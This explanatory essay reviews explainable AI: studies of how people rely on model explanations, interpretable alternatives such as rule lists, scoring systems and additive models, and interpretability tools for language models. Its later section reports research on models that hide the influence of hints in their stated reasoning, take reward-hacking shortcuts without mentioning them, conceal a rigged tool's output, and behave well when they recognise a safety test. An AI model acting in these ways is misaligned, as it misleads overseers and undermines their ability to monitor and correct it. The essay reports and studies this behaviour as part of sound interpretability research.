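The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When a student's first answer differed from a wrong AI prediction, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

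*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tests the four cases on more people. Its 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each judged 16 listings with advice from a language model, and half also saw the model's reasons. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, taking the opinions of three car experts as the correct answers.

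Giving people reasons for the model's advice made them more likely to follow it when it was right (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%), but did not help them catch its mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

Overall accuracy still rose by about three percentage points, because three-quarters of the advice was right. But the four groups scored between 61.8% and 66.9%, less than they would have scored by always following the model. When people override good advice this often, almost anything that makes them agree more will raise their score. More agreement could do harm where the model is mostly wrong, as with the patients over 80 in the pneumonia trial.

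Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. This similarly raised how often people followed right advice, from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it lowered how often they overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. They followed the model more when the two verdicts agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. When the verdicts disagreed, people's decisions did not change.

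*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the written explanations were and found that they did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. People's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, which matters in an emergency.

### The average effect

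A meta-analysis by Schemmer and others pools experiments that measured how well people perform a task with AI advice, with and without explanations. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that AI assistance helped people but explanations had no additional effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes these explanations as based on features or rules, so the result applies best to methods like LIME, SHAP and anchors, and is weaker evidence about arguments written by a language model.

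A larger analysis, which Mishra and colleagues also cite, covers 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The analysis doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, but it shows how hard it is for people to pick out an AI system's mistakes.

Explanations could have an average effect near zero and still help a lot in some tasks and do harm in others. People might also learn to use explanations better if they were told which of their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) pools ten studies that gave participants this feedback, some with explanations and some without. As the title suggests, researchers have not studied this possibility much.

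### When explanations help

Cohen and colleagues also found one of the largest benefits of explanations. They gave 80 students ten difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with predictions from ChatGPT-5. They selected questions on which it was right about six and wrong about four. Twenty students saw only the prediction, and three other groups of twenty saw something in addition:

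| Shown with the prediction | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations improved both parts of appropriate reliance. Students who saw them were also more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Agreeing with the AI more often could not have produced this result, so it is much stronger evidence than a gain in overall accuracy. But these students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, and the result comes from small groups of university students and ten questions.

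When Cohen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the visual puzzles, explanations gave no such advantage. Students who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

Radiologists have also benefited from language-model explanations, but the reason is less clear. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those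 who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis.

However, asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers. It was right in about 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it listed five diagnoses, its first choice was right in 65% of cases. So the radiologists who read the reasoning also got better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have made the most difference, so it doesn't settle the question either.

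Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give this little support. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list of five followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, so the list may have made them more likely to follow wrong advice. These comparisons are rough because the wrong diagnoses did not all occur on the same cases.

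### Making the answer cheaper to check

One hypothesis about these mixed results is that an explanation helps if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that how much people rely on a claim depends more on whether they can verify it independently than on whether it comes with an explanation.

Ideally, an explanation is easy to check, and a wrong answer can't have one that passes. Suppose, for example, that a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. Most people would need a while to confirm this, but if the program adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, they need only one multiplication. If it made the same claim about 8,053, which is prime, any factors it offered would fail the check.

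Heatmaps on brain scans lack both properties. The surgeon still has to interpret the bright region to judge whether it supports the diagnosis, and a wrong prediction can come with a plausible map. The SHAP values for the refused loan applicant don't make it easier to tell whether that person would have repaid.

The LSAT result fits the hypothesis fairly well. Each question contains the information needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text and may notice errors. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate the words back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may have taken extra effort. But the two experiments also used different models and explanations of different quality, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause.

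*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a related condition, that explanations should give people new information about the right answer. It re-analyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they could see for themselves. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

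If explanations help by making answers easier to check, they don't have to be true of the model to be useful. For example, it doesn't matter how the program found 83 and 97. But this kind of help would not tell a refused loan applicant why the bank's model refused them. It is also unavailable for many of the decisions people worry about most. Nobody can check at a bail hearing whether the defendant will reoffend, or during a loan application whether the applicant will repay, so an explanation of such a prediction can be persuasive without being verifiable.

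### Developers looking for faults

A clinician has to decide about one patient, often quickly, whereas an engineer debugging a model is looking for faults that affect many cases and can look at hundreds of explanations before drawing a conclusion. Explanations that are sometimes wrong may still give the engineer useful ideas to test.

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. They had trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. The students first saw ten of the program's predictions, eight of them correct. Ten of the 27 students trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three still trusted the program and 25 mentioned snow.

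The students did better than the clinicians who used the biased pneumonia model, though the clinicians' heatmaps also highlighted something irrelevant. The students knew that models can pick up accidental patterns in their training data, and the experimenters asked them directly whether they trusted the program and how they thought it worked. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and most did not know about this kind of bias.

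The wolf experiment is limited evidence about ordinary debugging. It had no comparison group that looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, and the researchers had planted a fault that is obvious once somebody points to it. Engineers usually don't know whether there is a fault, and different methods may give them conflicting explanations.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* also applies its method to this kind of work, comparing five types of explanation in a task where people audit a model for dangerous behaviour. The method defines in advance what the auditor has to decide and how serious each mistake would be, then measures how much the explanation improves the decisions.

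Developers can also test their suspicions about a program, which a clinician at the bedside usually can't do. An engineer who thinks it is responding to snow can paste a husky into a snowy scene and run the program again.

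## Models that need no added explanation

Anyone can see which features a readable model uses, whereas the engineer who suspects that a program responds to snow has to run tests to find out. If a readable model does the job as well as a black box, nobody needs add-on explanations, so it matters much less whether they are true, informative or helpful. Whether such a model exists depends on the task, especially on whether the data are tables or images.

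Rudin notes that the usual way to make a model of tabular data readable is to allow only a few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. A sparse decision tree uses only a few conditions. Older algorithms build such models one condition at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point. Rudin objects that the resulting models may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

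Newer algorithms look for the best model as a whole. They minimise

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

The size can be the number of rules in a list or the number of leaves (end points) in a tree, and λ is the penalty for each rule or leaf. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

Suppose we want a tree that reproduces the bank's decisions about the eight kinds of loan applicant, with λ at 0.01:

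| Tree | Leaves | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the job | 2 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| Asks about the job and one other feature | 3 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| Asks about all three features | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

The largest tree is best, but an algorithm that added a question only if it immediately removed some errors would never find this tree, because the second question removes no errors until the third is added.

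Finding the best model is hard because the number of possible models is enormous. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, uses theorems to eliminate large groups of rule lists without checking each one. Rudin reports that CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list for data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, the county whose COMPAS scores ProPublica analysed.

### Three rules against COMPAS

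The list that CORELS found predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, these rules are as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data and make each kind of mistake about as often. The rule list needs three facts, while the COMPAS questionnaire has 130 or more. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 3% of the list's predictions would be based on at least one wrong entry.

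Anyone can apply the rules by hand and notice their odd consequences. The list predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with two prior offences. Even if she commits no further offences, the prediction changes to an arrest on her 21st birthday and back on her 24th. The list also predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record. The rules may well be unfair, but a defence lawyer can object to the actual rule that decided the case.

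A judge can also see what the list leaves out, such as how serious the current charge is, and so knows to consider that separately. Rudin writes that COMPAS leaves this out too, and that many judges may not know it.

The comparison is good evidence that nobody needs COMPAS to make this prediction in Broward County. It doesn't show that either model is good enough for bail decisions. COMPAS gave medium or high scores to many defendants who did not reoffend, and a model with similar error rates will also be wrong about many people.

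### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives a whole number of points for each of a few facts and adds them up. Criminologists have used scoring systems since at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess's model for predicting parole violations gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Doctors have developed hundreds of them.

Rudin warns that fitting a logistic regression to data and rounding its weights tends to produce an inaccurate scoring system. An algorithm called RiskSLIM instead searches directly for whole-number points, for example from −10 to 10. It minimises a penalty for giving low probabilities to what actually happened, plus a constant λ for every fact that gets any points. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before using RiskSLIM.

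The bank could replace its formula with a scoring system. It would give 2 points for a job, 1 for savings and −1 for a past default, and lend to anyone with at least 2 points. This reproduces all eight decisions. The refused applicant has 1 point and can see that either savings or a clean record would add the point they need. They don't need a separate counterfactual explanation, because the scoring already shows which changes would get them the loan.

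### Additive models

Points are a crude way to represent something like age, whose effect may rise, level off and fall. An additive model gives each feature its own curve instead:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each function f depends on one feature. If the outcome is yes or no, a further step converts the sum to a probability. People can plot each function and read off exactly how much a given age or income adds to the sum.

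The Explainable Boosting Machine, described in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025), is a modern version of this. The algorithm cycles through the features many times. At each step, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors using only one feature. The trees for each feature add up to its curve. The algorithm repeats this process on different samples of the data and averages the results. It can also detect pairs of features that interact and add a term for each pair. With a term for job and savings, such a model could represent the bank's loan formula exactly.

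In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin and others submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes with explanations.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher, recalls in a talk on transparent models that neural networks were the most accurate but that the researchers chose logistic regression because they doubted the networks were safe.

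The researchers had reason to worry because one of the other methods, which produced readable if-then rules, had generated a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because asthma patients went to a doctor sooner, and doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

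When researchers later fitted an additive model, they found patterns that the rules had not revealed. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the original neural network had learned these patterns too, but nobody knew at the time. They could also correct the additive model by editing its curves. In later slides, Caruana (2022) gives the example of a misleading pattern above age 100, which the builders can remove by requiring that predicted risk never falls with age.

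Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma pattern holds in those records too. Caruana notes that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when doctors use it to choose the care. To notice the danger, somebody has to see the pattern and know what the model is for.

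An add-on explanation of the neural network might also have revealed the asthma pattern. But the researchers would then have had to check whether the explanation described the network accurately, and they could not have fixed the problem by editing the explanation.

Editing also has limits. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, points out that readable models, like add-on explanations, show which correlations a model uses, not what causes what. Flattening the asthma curve stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the hospital still doesn't know how many asthma patients would die without intensive care. Its records can hardly show this if most of those patients received it.

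### Readable models for images

A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, since a single pixel means nothing to a person. Researchers have therefore tried to build networks that use larger units.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, a layer near the end of the network picks out typical parts, or prototypes, for each species, such as the head of a blue jay. For a new photograph, the network measures how similar each part is to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. A user can see that it chose "clay-colored sparrow" because the head, throat and feathers resembled those in particular training photographs. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, so they are not an explanation added afterward.

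In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the estimate of beak shape is wrong, a user can correct it and see whether the prediction changes. The drawback is that developers must have people label the concepts in the training images.

Both designs are only partly readable. People can see that the network rated two patches as similar, or that it detected a curved beak, but not how, because an ordinary neural network still computes those results. A prototype network could match two birds because of the lighting, and a user who saw the two patches side by side might assume the match was based on the feathers.

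Rudin reports that prototype networks have been approximately as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, goes further and claims that readable methods don't lose accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for tabular data because it comes from advocates of these methods. It is also several years old, and newer black boxes may be more accurate than the ones used for comparison.

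### Why a simple accurate model often exists

Three rules can match COMPAS, and Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results, based on the Rashomon set. This set contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin, such as one percentage point, of the best model's.

The argument has three steps:

1. Because data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well, so the Rashomon set may be large.
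2. If the set is large and its models make diverse predictions, it probably includes some that a simpler function can approximate well.
3. A simple function that is close enough to an accurate model is accurate too, so the set probably contains a simple model.

The loan example shows why a simple model can be almost as accurate as a more complex one. Suppose the bank wants to predict who will repay, and 48% of applicants with a job, no savings and a past default do. Predicting default for all of them is right 52% of the time, and predicting repayment is right 48% of the time. Since they are an eighth of all applicants, the choice changes overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. A tree that uses only job status is then almost as accurate as the tree with three questions, and both are in the Rashomon set. If only 10% of these applicants repaid, the simpler tree would be ten percentage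 points less accurate and would no longer be in the set.

The argument is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict and the features are already meaningful, as in many loan or crime records. It is weaker for photographs, where people can usually agree on the right label and single pixels carry little meaning. Finding the simple model can also be computationally hard. Rudin qualifies the argument with words like "probably" and "often", so it gives a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

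A large Rashomon set also has a drawback. The two trees are almost equally accurate, but only one would approve the applicant in the example. Rudin considers having several models to choose from an advantage, because experts can pick the one they find most readable without losing accuracy. The applicant might reasonably complain that the decision depended on that choice.

### Accuracy on tables in 2025 and 2026

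*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Rudin wrote in 2018 that the differences in performance are often insignificant when features are meaningful.

Some recent comparisons still support this. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote results for three datasets, using the same ranking score as Selbæk and Hammer. The Explainable Boosting Machine matched XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees, on incomes (0.928 against 0.927) and card fraud (0.981 for both), and beat it on heart disease (0.898 against 0.851).

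Three datasets are too few to settle the matter, and a larger benchmark called TabArena is less favourable. It ranks methods by Elo ratings, as chess players are ranked. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 of doing better on a dataset. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give results for 51 datasets, including these:

| Model | Readable | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
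|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained model | no | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | no | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | yes | 949 | 34.6% |

The ratings imply that XGBoost beats the Explainable Boosting Machine on about two in three datasets, though the last column suggests the difference in error is usually small. The gap is wider on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity, and therefore narrower on the other 38, where it is to sort cases into categories, as lending and bail models do.

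The pretrained model would beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on almost every dataset. Developers train such models on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. The model then reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training. These models have improved quickly. *TabArena* (2025) reported that the best method's error was on average 15.0% lower than that of the tuned Explainable Boosting Machine. In the newer results, it was 21.2% lower.

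Credit scoring shows a similar pattern. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. On the same ranking score, the pretrained model TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764, boosted trees 0.750 and logistic regression 0.715. TabPFN-3 did better than logistic regression on all 14 datasets.

But Baesens and colleagues did not test the strongest readable candidates, which are sparse trees, rule lists and additive models with curves. When a dataset had more than 99 features, they combined them into at most 99 mixtures, so even the logistic regression would have been hard to read. Logistic regression did better in one respect, as its average predicted default rate was almost exactly right, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A lender could correct TabPFN-3's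 underprediction with a separate calibration step.

Pretrained models are also unusually hard to explain, because each prediction depends both on the lender's own records and on what the model learned from other tables. Baesens and colleagues ask which of these a feature attribution reflects, and whether the attribution stays the same when the lender supplies different records.

Rudin objects that all such benchmarks keep the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin and others found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They improved the predictions much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Benchmarks with fixed data cannot measure this advantage. However, a team could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on it.

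Black boxes are now more accurate on average than readable models on tabular data, but the difference is often small, and an average doesn't show that a particular bank or court needs a black box. Anyone who claims to need one for a given task should be able to show how much less accurate the best readable model is on that task.

### Labour and trade secrets

A common objection to readable models is that they take more work. Experts have to decide what "readable" means in their field and construct meaningful features, and many organisations have nobody trained to do this. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions, this work costs less than a flawed model. The objection is weaker for additive models, which are available in free software. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained theirs on three datasets, taking between 22 seconds and eight minutes for each. But a pretrained model takes even less effort,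 so many organisations will still lean towards black boxes.

A second objection comes from companies, because they could hardly charge for each prediction if customers could work it out from three published rules. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then publishing it. She also expects universities and charities to be interested in building such models.

Secrecy also protects companies from the consequences of their mistakes. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

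Companies also argue that people would cheat if they knew the rules. Rudin replies that a well-designed score measures something worth improving, so people can raise a credit score, for instance, only by becoming better credit risks. That is hard to achieve with a score based on correlations. If borrowers with several old accounts tend to repay, a published rule that rewards old accounts may encourage people to keep accounts they don't need. The COMPAS alternative is less vulnerable to such behaviour because defendants cannot change their age or their past offences.

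### How readable models can mislead

Correlated features cause problems for readable models as well as for add-on explanations. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, consider the extreme case of two identical features. An additive model can attribute their whole effect to either one, or split it between them, and still make the same predictions, but its curves would look quite different each time.

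They also generated artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three features. When they replaced one of the three in their model with a closely related feature, the typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. Someone who saw only the second model might conclude that the replacement influences the outcome and that the original feature doesn't matter.

In these cases the curves are still true of the model, and the mistake is to treat them as facts about the world. But readers can misunderstand the model itself if it contains interactions. Zhang and colleagues give this example:

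output = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1·x₁ − 0.1·x₂

If x₁ is smaller than x₂, raising it by 1 without passing x₂ increases the output by 0.9, even though the separate curves for both features slope downwards. To see this, a reader has to combine the curve with the interaction term, which gets harder the more such terms a model has. For correlated features, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several equally good models instead of one, so that they can see which conclusions depend on the choice of model.

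People can also overlook the errors of a model that is simple enough to follow. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others published experiments in 2021 in which participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the results. Those who saw a clear model with two features were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

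These participants were members of the public judging apartments one at a time, so the results are weak evidence about experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it, as the pneumonia researchers did. A hospital or court that adopts a readable model therefore can't count on its staff to catch errors case by case, and needs someone to examine the whole model in advance.

### Rudin's two proposals

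Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid deploying a black box when a readable model that performs as well exists. A vendor would have to look for such a model before selling a black box, and could be held accountable if somebody else found one. Rudin suggests treating the sale in that case as a form of false advertising. Given the Broward County evidence, the company behind COMPAS would have trouble defending its product as a predictor of arrests under this rule.

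This rule would be hard to apply in closer cases. A vendor can't prove that no readable model exists, only that certain methods failed to produce one. A regulator would have to specify which methods the vendor must try, on what data, and how small a difference counts as "the same". Rudin also accepts that if the rule applied too broadly, companies might stop working on problems where machine learning could do good.

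The weaker rule would let vendors sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A vendor of TabPFN-3 for credit scoring might have to report logistic regression's 0.715 next to TabPFN-3's 0.764. A bank could then decide whether the difference justifies using a black box.

A vendor would have an incentive to build the readable model badly. Rudin complains that machine-learning researchers already put too little effort into the simple models they compare with their own. She expects the risk of criticism to keep vendors careful under the weaker rule, but critics would need the vendor's data or similar data to show that a better readable model was possible.

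## Language models

Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models work on tabular data. Nobody has a list of rules that can translate a letter, summarise a medical record or write a program, so it is much harder to dispute that these tasks need a black box. Some people who use language models still don't need one. A bank that types three facts about an applicant into a chatbot and asks whether to lend could use the three-line scoring system instead.

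When a task requires a language model, developers can use add-on tools to explain an existing one, or train one in which some of the internal quantities have names that people understand. Even the second kind is a neural network with billions of parameters, so it is "readable" in a narrower sense than a short list of rules is.

### How a language model chooses a word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly by using information from other tokens. At the end, the model computes a score for every token y that it could write:

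score(y) = h · W_y

Here h is the final list of activations and W_y is a list of weights for y. The dot means the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities, and the model picks one. A 500-word answer therefore takes hundreds of predictions, each with its own explanation.

Feature attribution can highlight the input words that affected a prediction, but this is less informative for a language model than for a loan application. Sun's example is a program that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but the highlights don't show that the program matched the Rodney in the claim with the Rodney in the evidence. Methods like SHAP also need a substitute for a missing word, and a substitute that wasn't in the model's training data can distort the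 result, as grey patches in a photograph can.

### Stated reasoning

The easiest explanation to get from a language model is one that it writes itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Users can also ask for a justification afterwards. The model computes each new token from all the text before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer but a later justification can't.

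But much of the computation happens in the activations, and ordinary training does not require the written steps to match it. To test whether they do, researchers usually plant a cue and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

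Chen and others also trained a model in six artificial settings where it could earn rewards through an illegitimate shortcut. It learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These models date from early 2025, but newer ones also leave out things that affect their answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one, but when they added a line of code implying a reward for even numbers to its instructions, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt can alter this behaviour.

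In another case, they asked the same model to do a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. A user would have got the correct answer but a false impression of where it came from.

A test with a planted cue can detect only the omission of that cue. It doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning was irrelevant, and on a long calculation a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down the intermediate steps. The contents of the reasoning are also better evidence than its omissions. An engineer learns something important when a model writes that it will cheat on a test and then does, but much less when it writes nothing about cheating.

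A model's written reasoning may be becoming less valuable as evidence, because overseers can rely on it less when the model can work out more in its activations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters and wants to know whether the model's activations encode that an applicant is pregnant. Researchers could collect letters from pregnant and non-pregnant applicants, record the activations for each letter, and train a probe to distinguish the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new letters, the activations contain the information.

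A model may make no use of the information a probe reads from its activations. For example, a model could have only two activations, one for having a job and one for having savings, and an output of 50·job + 0·savings. A probe could read the savings perfectly, though they have no effect on the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from networks with random weights.

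Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern in its activations by changing the activations and watching the output. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, describes an example from safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted from the activations a pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

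This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the intervention changed what the model did. The 8% is a rough figure, because the intervention reduced the model's recognition of tests but didn't eliminate it. Changing activations can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore warns that a model may not normally use a direction that steers it.

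Probes are also limited to facts that somebody has thought to look for. The bank would find out about pregnancy only if it had probed for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful patterns without naming them in advance. They turned to this method because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

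A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern the autoencoder learns, and each a is the strength of that pattern in the text. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises the use of many patterns at once, so most of the strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers then name a pattern, or "feature", by looking at the texts in which it is strong. In a Claude model, they found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behaviour.

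An accurate sum doesn't guarantee that the model computes with these patterns. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests, including tests where researchers edit a feature to change the output. Training the same autoencoder from different random starting points produces different features. As with the bank's surrogate trees, several descriptions can fit equally well.

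Researchers may never have needed the second network. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons are mostly readable and that researchers misinterpreted the early examples. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if strong positive and strong negative activations count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

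Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The news report quotes sceptics, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone who can identify most of a model's parts may still have no idea how the model produces its output.

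### Tracing features through the model

An attribution graph is meant to show how a language model's parts work together on one prompt. Researchers build it from the features of sparse autoencoders and use gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affected later features and the final output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate the rigged tool. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, so the model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. Its reply drew on both that early answer and the tool's 492, but more on the early answer. A list of important words could not have shown this, because the number 491 did not appear in the prompt.

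The graph explains the model's answer to a single sum. Any faults in the features carry over into the graph, and the gradients only estimate the features' effects. Building a graph takes much more work than reading the model's own explanation, so investigators tend to do it when they already have a suspicion to check.

### Translating activations into text

The newest tools try to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model to do this. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, and it works as follows:

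1. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
3. The first copy gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and the second copy learns to reconstruct more accurately.

The reconstruction is a substitute for a direct check. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't simply compare the description with the truth. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

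1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activations)

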